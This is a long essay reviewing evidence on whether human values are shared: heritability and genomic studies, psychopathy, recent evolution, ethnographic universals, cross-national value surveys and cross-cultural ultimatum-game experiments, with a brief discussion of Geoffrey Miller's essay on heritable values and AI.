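Twin studies estimate genetic influence without examining genes. Genome-wide association studies test a great many DNA variants, one at a time, to see whether people who carry them score differently on a trait. The study that pooled the 12,000 twin pairs also included a genome-wide analysis of political ideology in three samples, about 11,400 people in total. No variant passed the usual statistical threshold, which is what we would expect if thousands of variants each have a tiny effect.

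Studies with larger samples do find associations. Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) studied willingness to take risks in more than a million people and found 99 regions of the genome associated with it. A polygenic score based on such results, which adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries, explained only about 1.6 percent of the differences between people in risk-taking. Geneticists use the term "missing heritability" for the gap between what twin studies lead them to expect and what they can trace to DNA.

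Some of the associations are also misleading. If wealthy families carry a certain variant more often, it will be associated with whatever wealth brings. Comparing siblings avoids this problem because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a genetic difference between siblings cannot be due to their parents' income or ancestry. When Laurence Howe and colleagues (2022) compared about 178,000 siblings, the estimated effects of variants on height shrank by roughly a tenth, but those on years of schooling shrank by nearly half.

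Parents' genes can affect children who do not inherit them. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2018) found in Iceland that genetic variants parents had not passed on still predicted their children's schooling, about 30 percent as strongly as the variants they had passed on. The variants that were not passed on presumably worked through the homes the parents provided. Alexander Young and colleagues, also using Icelandic data, estimated the heritability of schooling at 17 percent, compared with about 40 percent in twin studies.

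Values, like schooling, depend on family, class and whom people marry, so twin estimates of genetic influence on values could be too high for similar reasons. Nobody knows by how much, because there are no family-based studies of values on this scale. Some genetic influence does seem to remain when siblings are compared. Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied just over 300 families and found that the sibling with the higher polygenic score for intelligence tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian.

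One possible explanation for missing heritability is that earlier studies overlooked rare variants. In November 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues published an analysis of the complete genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Across 34 traits, DNA accounted on average for about 88 percent of the heritability they estimated from relatives in the same database, including 20 percentage points from rare variants. So for many traits, little heritability is missing compared with the estimates from relatives.

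But the standard was resemblance between relatives, which gives lower figures for some traits than twin studies do, and most of the 34 traits were physical or medical. The comparison was also between families, so it was open to the confounding that sibling studies are designed to remove. The question in the title of *Missing compared to what?*, a 2018 review of genes and culture, is still relevant, because if twin studies counted some cultural influence as genetic, part of the heritability that seems to be missing never existed. The evidence that genes influence values is strong, but I would put little weight on any particular percentage.

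### Different settings of a shared design

These findings are compatible with the argument that complex mental machinery must be universal, because that argument allows for heritable differences in the strength of shared mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides even regard such differences as natural experiments, since how genes disturb a mechanism can reveal how it is put together. The questionnaires also depend on people being alike in many ways. Researchers can ask everyone how much they value loyalty only because practically everyone understands loyalty as something a person might care about.

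Giving people the same experiences would bring their values closer together, but it would not make them agree. Suppose the heritability of valuing tradition is 40 percent. If everyone in the population had had the same experiences, and genes still had the same effects, 40 percent of the variance would remain. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical distance between two people would fall only to √0.4, or about 63 percent, of what it was. Even if the heritability were 15 percent, the distance would fall only to about 39 percent.

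Heritability does not limit how much a population's average can change. Height is highly heritable, yet South Korean women born in 1996 were on average about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Attachment to tradition could likewise weaken in everyone while the most traditional people remained more traditional than the rest.

### Geoffrey Miller on heritable values and AI

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller brought this research into the debate about artificial intelligence in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He criticizes shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that the genome supplies some crude reward circuits, which help people learn most of their values from experience. Miller considers this close to a "blank slate" view. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs that found an average heritability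 of 49 percent. He also argues that if genes only set up a simple system before birth, their influence should fade as people grow up, whereas the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

The evidence counts against the idea that differences in values come entirely from upbringing. It is weaker evidence against shard theory, because people could learn their values and still differ for genetic reasons. If one child finds novelty more rewarding than another, the two may learn to value different things from the same experiences. In the discussion of Miller's essay, a defender of the theory asked how development could make an abstract motive heritable, such as wanting dollar bills. Genes could easily affect the strength of that desire even though no gene could specify it.

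Miller suggests four ways heritability might matter for an AI meant to serve human values. The AI could predict a person's values from their genome, or from the values of their relatives. It could use genetic links between traits to infer, say, someone's political values from their tastes as a consumer. And if a person's stated values differed greatly from the genetic prediction, the cause might be successful education or a lifetime of indoctrination, which raises the question of which values are authentic.

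The first suggestion is a long way off, since a genetic score built from a million people explains only 1.6 percent of differences in risk-taking. The last has a deeper problem, because researchers would have to build the genetic prediction from the values of people living in an actual society. If that society had indoctrinated everybody, the prediction would include the effects of the indoctrination, and the AI could not use it to learn what anyone would have valued otherwise.

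### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a harder case for the view that everyone has the same moral emotions at different strengths. People high in psychopathy are callous, manipulative and impulsive, and feel little guilt. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 4.5 percent of adults have psychopathy across all measures, but only 1.2 percent by the strictest clinical checklist. The trait is substantially heritable. Essi Viding and colleagues studied 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes.

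In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that some psychopaths follow an alternative strategy of cheating. Cheats do best while they are rare and other people are trusting, so frequency-dependent selection could keep a small number of them in the population. She thought other psychopaths become antisocial in response to a harsh environment, as a conditional strategy. The rival view is that psychopathy is a disorder in which something has damaged the machinery that normally produces fear, guilt and sympathy.

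Leslie Pullman and colleagues (2021) tried to decide between these views with a meta-analysis of handedness. Disturbances in early brain development make people more likely to be left-handed or mixed-handed, and both are unusually common among patients with schizophrenia. If psychopathy is a disorder of development, they should be unusually common among psychopaths too. Across 16 studies, psychopaths were no more likely than other people to be left-handed or mixed-handed, whether in the general public, among offenders or among psychiatric patients. Among offenders, those who scored higher on callousness and manipulation tended to be right-handed more often, while those who scored higher on impulsive and antisocial behaviour tended to be right-handed less often.

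This counts against one version of the disorder view, but handedness is a crude sign of brain development, and many disorders might not affect it. Even a lack of damage would not show that psychopathy is an adaptation. Better evidence for that comes from a study of 289 violent offenders by Daniel Krupp and colleagues, who found that the more psychopathic offenders were less likely to have harmed their relatives. If psychopathy evolved as a strategy for exploiting others, psychopathic people should tend to spare their kin. However, psychopathic offenders may just spend more time among strangers.

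Other evidence suggests that psychopathy is an impairment. A 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues found that people high in psychopathy were worse at recognising several emotions in faces and voices, including happiness and surprise. It is hard to see how misreading people would benefit a manipulator. Most studies also find that psychopathy varies along a continuum, with no clear boundary between people who have it and people who don't. It may well be the extreme end of many ordinary differences, in which case neither explanation is quite right.

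Whether psychopathy is an evolved design or a defect matters for the claim that human minds are alike. If it is a defect, human minds could still share a universal design, just as blindness is compatible with eyes being part of that design. The distinction hardly matters for agreement in values, because classifying a man's indifference to his victims as a disorder does not make him care about them.

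### Evolution in the last 10,000 years

The differences discussed so far are between individuals. Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argued in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009) that populations, too, probably differ slightly in psychology for genetic reasons. Kaj Sotala summarised the book in his 2010 essay *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* to challenge the belief in psychological unity that prevailed among Yudkowsky's readers.

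Cochran and Harpending accept that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but argue that it is long enough for simpler changes with large effects. For example, a Russian breeding programme produced friendly foxes in forty years, and dog breeds only a couple of centuries old differ markedly in temperament. Farming brought new diets and diseases, and larger populations produced more mutations for selection to act on. According to Sotala's summary, new genetic variants have spread over the past few thousand years at about 100 times the long-term rate, and some of them affect the brain.

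Their suggestion most relevant to values is that farming and government made people more submissive, because rulers killed those who defied them and an aggressive man had more opportunities to get into trouble in a crowded village than in a small band. One reader replied that rulers had many descendants and no reason to be submissive, so selection might have favoured a mixture.

The general argument is reasonable, and the spread of the gene for digesting milk shows that selection can change a population within a few thousand years. The examples from breeding are weaker, because breeders let only a small minority of animals reproduce, which is far harsher than most natural selection. Cochran and Harpending had a plausible selection pressure for submissiveness but no genes known to affect it.

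### Small differences that add up

A common reply to such claims is that most human genetic variation lies within groups. Tooby and Cosmides cite an estimate of 85 percent and say the average genetic difference between two Swiss neighbours is therefore about twelve times greater than that between the average Swiss and the average Peruvian. Genetic differences between groups are almost always differences in how common a gene variant is, rather than in whether the group has it.

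Cochran and Harpending answer that about 70 percent of the genetic variation in dogs is also within breeds. A Great Dane may carry a gene variant that makes dogs small, but Great Danes have more of the variants that make dogs large, and the differences add up.

A calculation shows that their logic is sound. Suppose 100 genes affect a trait, and at each one the variant that raises the trait has a frequency of 55 percent in one group and 45 percent in the other. Then only 1 percent of the variation at each gene is between the groups. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so people carry an average of 110 raising variants in the first group and 90 in the second. The standard deviation within each group is about 7, so the averages are nearly three standard deviations apart.

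But this requires all 100 differences to point the same way. If chance decided which group more often had the variant that raises the trait at each gene, most of the differences would cancel out, and the group averages would typically be only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. In dogs, the differences point the same way because breeders selected for size. The 85 percent figure therefore does not rule out a large difference between human groups, but a claim that such a difference exists needs evidence that selection pushed many genes in the same direction in one group and not in the other.

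### Ancient DNA

Researchers can look for such selection directly by reading DNA from old skeletons. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues released the largest such study until then, with DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years and from 6,510 living people. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common in a way that migration and chance could not easily explain. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted, far more than earlier studies had found. For example, the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose in frequency from about 0 to 20 percent in 4,000 years.

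They also found that selection had changed combinations of variants. Polygenic scores for body fat fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. Scores for schizophrenia also fell, while scores for intelligence test results, income and years of schooling rose.

These results support Cochran and Harpending's view that human evolution continued after farming began, and they make it harder to argue that selection did not affect the brain. But there were no schools in the Neolithic, and the researchers say it is unclear which traits were useful then. The variants now associated with schooling might have spread because they affected health or the age at which people had children. None of the study's scores measured a value. The study also covers only Europe and western Asia, so it does not show whether people elsewhere changed in the same way.

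### Comparing populations

Comparing polygenic scores between populations can be misleading, as research on height shows. Several studies reported that selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams, led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail, repeated the analysis with data from the UK Biobank, whose participants were more uniform in ancestry, and the evidence mostly disappeared. The earlier scores had picked up slight differences in ancestry that happened to correlate with height. The error in each variant's estimated effect was tiny, but the errors were in the same direction, so they added up as real effects would.

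Values are more vulnerable to this mistake than height is. Geneticists illustrate it with an imaginary study of chopstick use in a city with residents of East Asian and European descent. Any variant that is more common in East Asia will be associated with using chopsticks, although it has no effect on dexterity. A study of respect for parents or belief in God could go wrong in the same way, since people get their customs and their genes from the same ancestors.

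Polygenic scores also transfer poorly between populations. Alicia Martin and colleagues (2019) found that scores based mainly on Europeans were about half as accurate in people of East Asian ancestry as in Europeans, and less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry. One reason is that the variants in a score are often only markers for nearby variants that affect the trait, and how often the two occur together differs between populations. Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy also varied within a single ancestry group in Britain, depending on people's age, sex and social circumstances.

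Even if differences in values are highly heritable within each of two populations, the difference between the populations may not be genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined planting two handfuls of seed from the same sack, one in rich soil and one in poor. Within each plot, the soil is uniform, so all the differences in height are genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil. Countries differ in schooling, religion, law and wealth, any of which could have made their people's values different.

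No one has shown, for any value, that a difference between two populations is partly genetic. To show this, researchers would have to identify genetic variants that affect the value and confirm those effects by comparing siblings in both populations. They would also have to show that the variants differ in frequency between the populations by more than chance would produce, and that they have the same effects in both environments.

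## What ethnographic records and surveys show about shared values

Researchers can measure how much values differ between populations without genetic data, whatever causes the differences. Anthropologists have recorded what people praise and condemn in hundreds of societies, and psychologists and economists have asked people in dozens of countries the same questions.

Donald Brown's list of human universals, which Yudkowsky cites in support of psychological unity, is the best-known catalogue of what societies have in common. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) defines universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind that occur among all peoples known to ethnography and history, "so far as the record has been examined".

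Brown (2017), in *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, recalls that he took up the subject partly because he lost a bet. Donald Symons had claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour were universal, and Brown, a relativist like most anthropologists of the time, bet against him. Researchers had also refuted some famous counterexamples to universals in the early 1980s. Ekkehart Malotki's field research, for instance, showed that the Hopi had a sense of time, contrary to what Benjamin Lee Whorf had written. In his 1991 book, Brown presented the apparent universals as an ethnography of an imaginary society, the Universal People.

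Brown compiled the list mainly from behaviour and speech that ethnographers had noted. It leaves out near-universals, which most but not all cultures have, and conditional universals, which a culture always has if it has some other trait. Brown does not claim that everything on the list evolved; people learn to cook with fire, for example. He also concedes that many ethnographies omit the details needed to confirm a universal, and he would now reconsider his inclusion of the Oedipus complex.

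### Universal categories and universal preferences

The version of the list that Brown supplied for Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002) includes "beliefs about death" and "beliefs about disease". These categories are universal, but beliefs about what happens after death and what makes people ill differ between societies.

Every society may recognise marriage, but some allow a man several wives, some let parents choose the partner, and some forbid divorce. A universal preference would have to be more specific, such as a preference for letting people choose their own spouses. Promising comes closer to a shared value, because the practice could hardly exist unless people generally disapproved of breaking promises. But two societies that both disapprove could still disagree about whether a man may break his word to a stranger in order to help his brother.

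Brown also lists some universals that look more like values, including generosity, hospitality and respect for property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, point out that his book gives no data for these claims, and treat the claims as hypotheses awaiting evidence. They cite a database in which 70 of the 84 cultures with relevant information recognised private property. Some of the other 14 may have had unrecorded property rules, but on these figures private property is only a near-universal.

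### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry and his co-authors tested a narrower claim. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions, some evolved and some invented, to the problems people face when they can gain by cooperating. Selection favours helping relatives because relatives share genes. People who exchange favours need protection against cheats. Rivals for the same land do better if they compare their strength, divide the land or leave it to whoever had it first instead of fighting to the death. The researchers used problems like these to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted every society would consider good.

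They searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, for evidence from 60 societies chosen to represent the main regions of the world. A society qualified only if the archive held at least 1,200 pages about it and a professional ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Using subject headings and keywords, they found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read all of them and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements through discussion.

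The final dataset had 962 observations, and in 961 of them people regarded the cooperative behaviour as good. The last column of the table shows how well the coders agreed before their discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Behaviour | Observations of approval | Share of the 60 societies | Initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% | 0.52 |
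| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 72% | 0.66 |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% | 0.65 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% | 0.56 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% | 0.14 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% | 0.75 |

The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people. An ethnographer reported that they admired a person who stole openly, because doing so showed he was not afraid of the others. But seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

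Where the researchers did not find a moral in a society, the reason was mostly gaps in the record, and they found more of the seven morals in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive. They rarely found fairness, partly because they counted the division of a resource only if it resolved or prevented a conflict. The ethnographies often recorded praise for sharing in general, but it was usually unclear whether the sharing was with kin, friends or anyone.

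The evidence is therefore much stronger for some of the seven than for others. If the nine societies with evidence about fairness were a random sample and included no counterexamples, the true share of counterexamples could still be as high as 28 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For property, with 54 societies, the limit is about 5 percent.

The coding rules also made approval easy to find. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as moral approval, so an ethnographer's choice of words could affect the result. Respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who admired raids on their neighbours could still count as respecting property. Reciprocity included revenge, but societies clearly differ in how they view it. Curry and his co-authors cite a survey of 168 societies in which 90 considered it legitimate for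 a kin group to take vengeance, and only 38 considered it a duty.

### When two goods conflict

Both the camp member and the shopkeeper would count as approving of helping kin and of fairness, although they disagree about which comes first in the case of the antelope. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between values. But they noticed 18 passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them involving a conflict between family and group. Their impression was that family came first in some societies and the group in others. Similarly, the duty of revenge was overwhelming in some societies, while in others the desire for solidarity overrode it.

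They regard this variation as compatible with their theory, since societies that face different problems should prioritize different solutions. That is reasonable, but it means the universal part of morality does not settle many of the disputes people have. The philosopher David Wong gives an example from a single tradition in his comment on the study. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family loyalty and justice, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

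The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count as evidence against the theory. Curry and his co-authors allow that people may condemn one kind of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. They explain the Chuuk exception in much the same way, saying that admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property. Unless researchers can say beforehand which kind of cooperation will take priority, they could explain away almost any counterexample like this.

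Bloom also argued that morality covers more than cooperation. He said that people everywhere care what happens to the bodies of the dead, and that their outrage at a man who has sex with a pig does not come from thinking he is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the example of the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say people uphold even when starving. Curry and his co-authors replied that rules about corpses may protect public health and that many rules about sex may turn out to concern cooperation, though they admit that nobody understands sexual morality well yet. The study therefore shows that people widely approve of certain kinds of cooperation, but the rest of morality could be much less uniform.

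### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Hand-coding was too slow to cover the whole archive, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words. They listed words and phrases for following and for violating each of the seven morals, and asked colleagues for more. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database that links words of related meaning, but many of the suggestions were irrelevant. For example, "member" can mean male genitalia as well as someone who belongs to a group, and WordNet included synonyms for the first meaning. Two of the researchers therefore checked every term by hand.

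The researchers applied the word lists to the original 60 societies and 196 others. They again found most of the seven morals in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The results agreed with the earlier hand-coding well enough that the researchers considered the lists validated.

This is a useful check on the judgement of the original coders, but not on the ethnographers, since both studies rely on the same archive. A word count is also less informative than a careful reading, because it counts the word "loyalty" whether an ethnographer praises young men's loyalty or writes that they no longer show any. *Moral universals* is better evidence of how widely people talk about these seven matters than of what they think about them.

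According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious beliefs in 15 cultures, databases built from ethnographies have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. Another difficulty is what anthropologists call Galton's problem. If twenty neighbouring peoples inherited a rule about property from common ancestors, or borrowed it from each other, their shared rule is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Curry and his co-authors drew their 60 societies from a sample designed to reduce this problem, though they say it does not eliminate it. Adding the rest of the archive gives more cases, but more of them are likely to be related.

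### Schwartz's ranking of values

Surveys ask people directly what matters to them, so they can measure priorities, which the ethnographic studies could not. Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derived ten types of value from three requirements that every human group faces: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating with each other, and surviving as a group. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz adds that pursuing one type can help or hinder pursuing another. For example, a person who seeks power over others will often find it hard to treat them as equals.

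Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared answers from 63 nations. People rated some 56 values, such as honesty, wealth or social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1, for values opposed to their principles, to 7, for values of supreme importance. The researchers had samples of adults from 13 nations that were representative or nearly so, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54. On average, the three groups ranked the ten types in almost the same order:

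| Type of value | Goal | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Justice and welfare for everyone | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Restraint, obedience to norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
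| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status, wealth and control of others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi tested how far individual nations shared this order by correlating each sample's ratings with the average of the other samples. Among the 13 adult samples, the typical correlation was 0.92, and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80. The results for teachers and students were similar. The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where the average correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In every black African sample, the average person put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines.

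If neighbouring societies had copied their priorities from each other, nations should resemble the rest of their region more than they resemble the world as a whole. In Africa they did, but in the four other regions with enough data the difference was very small. Recent borrowing between neighbours is therefore unlikely to explain the worldwide pattern, though older or wider influences, such as the spread of schooling, still could.

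Two groups can differ in their values even when their averages are highly correlated. Across the ten types of value, the teachers' and students' averages correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten. Teachers cared more about tradition, security and conformity, and students more about pleasure, novelty and success.

The average can also hide disagreement within a nation. If half the population puts tradition first and stimulation last, and the other half does the reverse, both values will come out near the middle of the national ranking, even though almost nobody ranks them there.

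Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the common ranking by what groups need. A group cannot survive unless its members help each other, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage benevolence. It also needs people who will work and solve problems, and it has to allow them some pleasure. This explanation does not require a genetic preference for any of the ten value types. Cultural selection could have produced the same ranking if societies that failed to teach benevolence broke up. A shared ranking also does not give everyone the same goals. Benevolence is concern for people close to oneself, so two families who both rank it first may still compete for the same job, each wanting it for their own son.

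### More variation inside countries than between them

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much of the variation in values lies between countries. They used three data sets: almost 42,000 students and teachers from 67 countries, about 42,000 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and about 85,000 people from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. Each data set measured values differently, so a result that appeared in all three was unlikely to depend on one questionnaire. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values.

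Economists have found a similar pattern in preferences. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, present the Global Preference Survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. It covers:

- patience, the willingness to give something up now for a larger benefit later
- willingness to take risks
- positive reciprocity, the tendency to return favours
- negative reciprocity, the tendency to punish unfair treatment
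- altruism
- trust

Falk and colleagues collected the answers through the 2012 Gallup World Poll. They used experiments to select and validate the questions, adjusted sums of money to mean roughly the same in each country, and tested the questions in several countries first. Preferences differed substantially between countries but even more within them. Country averages were related to religion, language structure, the land's suitability for farming, income per person and the frequency of armed conflict. Within countries, people's preferences were related to how much they saved, what work they did and how much they helped others, which suggests that the answers reflected preferences people act on.

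It is tempting to read "more variation within countries than between them" as good news for agreement, and a worked example shows why we should be careful. Suppose researchers measure how much weight people in two countries think an official should give to family ties when hiring. The scores in each country follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, at 0.25, so the area they have in common is

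overlap = 2 × Φ(−0.25) ≈ 2 × 0.401 ≈ 80 percent

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If the two populations are the same size, only about 6 percent of the total variance is between the countries. A randomly chosen person from the first country would score higher than one from the second about 36 percent of the time.

Suppose both countries vote on whether officials may hire their relatives, and everyone with a score above 0.25 votes yes. The proposal gets 40 percent of the vote in the first country and 60 percent in the second, so the countries adopt opposite laws even though their distributions overlap by 80 percent.

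People disagree almost as much within countries as between them. Two randomly chosen people from the same country would vote differently 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for two people from different countries. Small differences between country averages are therefore evidence against the idea that each culture has its own values, but not evidence that people agree.

Small differences between averages have larger effects at the extremes. If only people who score above 2 would resign rather than pass over a relative, about 2.3 percent of people in the first country would resign and 6.7 percent in the second, nearly three times the share.

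### Men and women

Tooby and Cosmides expect men and women to differ in some evolved mechanisms, so their values may differ too. In the Global Preference Survey, Falk and colleagues found that preferences varied with gender, but that the relationship was partly specific to each country. Evolved differences could explain part of the gender gap, but since the gap varies between countries, it must also depend on something that differs between them.

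Even if a sex difference appeared in every society, men's and women's values could still overlap heavily. If men rated power 0.3 standard deviations higher than women on average, the formula above gives an overlap of about 88 percent between the two distributions. A randomly chosen man would rate power higher than a randomly chosen woman only about 58 percent of the time.

A gap between men's and women's values that varied with wealth would be hard to interpret. Suppose women cared more than men about helping others, and the difference was larger in richer countries. If women were more caring only because their societies assigned them that role, we would expect the gap to shrink as their opportunities expanded. A wider gap would fit better with the idea that poor people have to behave alike to get by, and that wealth gives men and women more freedom to follow different preferences. That would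 be compatible with an evolutionary account of the difference but would not establish it, because those preferences could also come from upbringing.

The wider gap could also be an artefact. If answers were less reliable in the poorer countries, random error would make any group difference there look smaller relative to the spread of scores. People might also rate themselves against others of their own sex, especially where men and women live more separate lives. A woman who rated herself as average in caring might mean average for a woman, which would hide the difference from men. Galton's problem also arises, since rich countries are often neighbours.

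Surveying the same countries as they grow richer would help to separate these explanations, because lasting national differences in how people answer questionnaires would matter less. If wealth does give people more freedom to follow their differing preferences, removing constraints on them could make their values less alike.

### Translation and the use of scales

International surveys have to ask the same question in many languages. Schwartz and Bardi used 39 language versions and checked them by back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back for comparison with the original. Even so, words for a value such as honour or loyalty may differ in meaning between languages. Schwartz and Bardi argue that if the choice of words mattered a lot, the 39 versions would have produced different rankings. They also split the questionnaire into random halves twenty times, and the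 two halves gave broadly similar results, with an average correlation of 0.82 after a correction for length. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on a few oddly worded items.

People also use rating scales differently. One person gives almost everything a 6 or a 7, while another with the same priorities stays between 3 and 5. If these habits vary by country, raw averages will show differences in values that do not exist. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for this by shifting the ratings so that every sample had the same overall average. The correction is sensible for comparing priorities, but it would also remove a real difference if people in one country took all their values more seriously than people in another.

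Some people are also unused to rating abstract words on a nine-point scale. Schwartz and Bardi judged the answers from six of their 123 samples to be less reliable. These samples came from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, and included several that departed most from the common ranking. Unreliable answers cannot fully explain these departures, because the African samples agreed closely with each other, with average correlations above 0.9. It seems more likely that many of the people surveyed in Africa did put conformity first.

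### What "loyalty" means in a particular case

For the question of shared values, the questionnaire's most serious limitation is that it asks about values such as loyalty and social justice in general terms. Schwartz intended this. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, distinguishes values from norms and attitudes on the grounds that values transcend specific actions and situations. General questions let researchers compare a teacher in Japan with one in Brazil, but they miss most disagreements about loyalty, which are about who owes it to whom and what people may sacrifice for it rather than whether it is good.

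The questionnaire also asks about principles that guide a person's own life, which may differ from the rules that person would impose on others. Two devout men may both give tradition the highest rating, even though one thinks his neighbours should be free to ignore it and the other wants the police to enforce it.

The camp member and the shopkeeper might also rate loyalty, honesty and helpfulness identically, in which case a survey would show perfect agreement between them. Researchers would have to ask about the antelope and the job to find out how they differ.

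## What experiments repeated across societies show

An experimenter could describe the antelope and the job to both the camp member and the shopkeeper, then change one detail, such as making the cousin the best-qualified candidate. If the shopkeeper then forgives the clerk, his complaint was about merit, but if he is still angry, he objects to people hiring their relatives. Experimenters can also use real money, so that people have to pay to be generous instead of only approving of generosity. Both are hard to do in a survey. But an experiment usually covers one or two unfamiliar choices, often made by only a few dozen people in each place.

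### Dividing a day's wages

In the ultimatum game, two players who don't know each other's identity divide a sum of money. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who knew this would offer the minimum. University students typically offer 40 to 45 percent, and they refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time.

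In 1996 Joseph Henrich reported that the Machiguenga of Peru offered much less than students and accepted almost everything. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, then compared 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. Their 564 pairs of players divided sums worth at least a day's wages. These are some of the results:

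| Group | Pairs | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |

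(In Lamalera the researcher showed the second players invented offers.)

No society had a majority who offered the minimum, but average offers varied far more than they had among students. The offers often resembled what people did in daily life. Aché hunters commonly leave their prey outside the camp for others to find, and the meat goes to all the other households equally. The Hadza share meat too, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. They share partly because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the game, many Hadza made low offers and many refused them.

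The Au and Gnau sometimes offered more than half, and other players often refused these offers. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward time.

Two features of a society accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers. Offers were higher where people's livelihoods depended more on cooperating with non-relatives, and where markets, settlements and political units were larger. The fieldworkers ranked the societies on these features, in some cases by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order, so the measures are subjective. But in a second round of studies, published in 2010, Henrich and his colleagues measured market integration by the share of their food that people bought, and again found more equal offers where that share was higher.

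A person's sex, age, wealth and schooling predicted little about their offer. Group membership accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was within groups, as in the surveys of values and preferences.

### Fairness or fear of refusal

A generous offer may come from a selfish person. Suppose a man with 100 coins wants to keep as many as he can. If he is playing with students who refuse offers of 20 half the time and always accept 50, offering 20 earns him 40 coins on average (0.5 × 80) and offering 50 earns him 50, so he would split the money equally. With the Machiguenga, who refused only one of ten offers of 20 percent or less, he would offer 15, which earns him about 76 coins on average (0.9 × 85).

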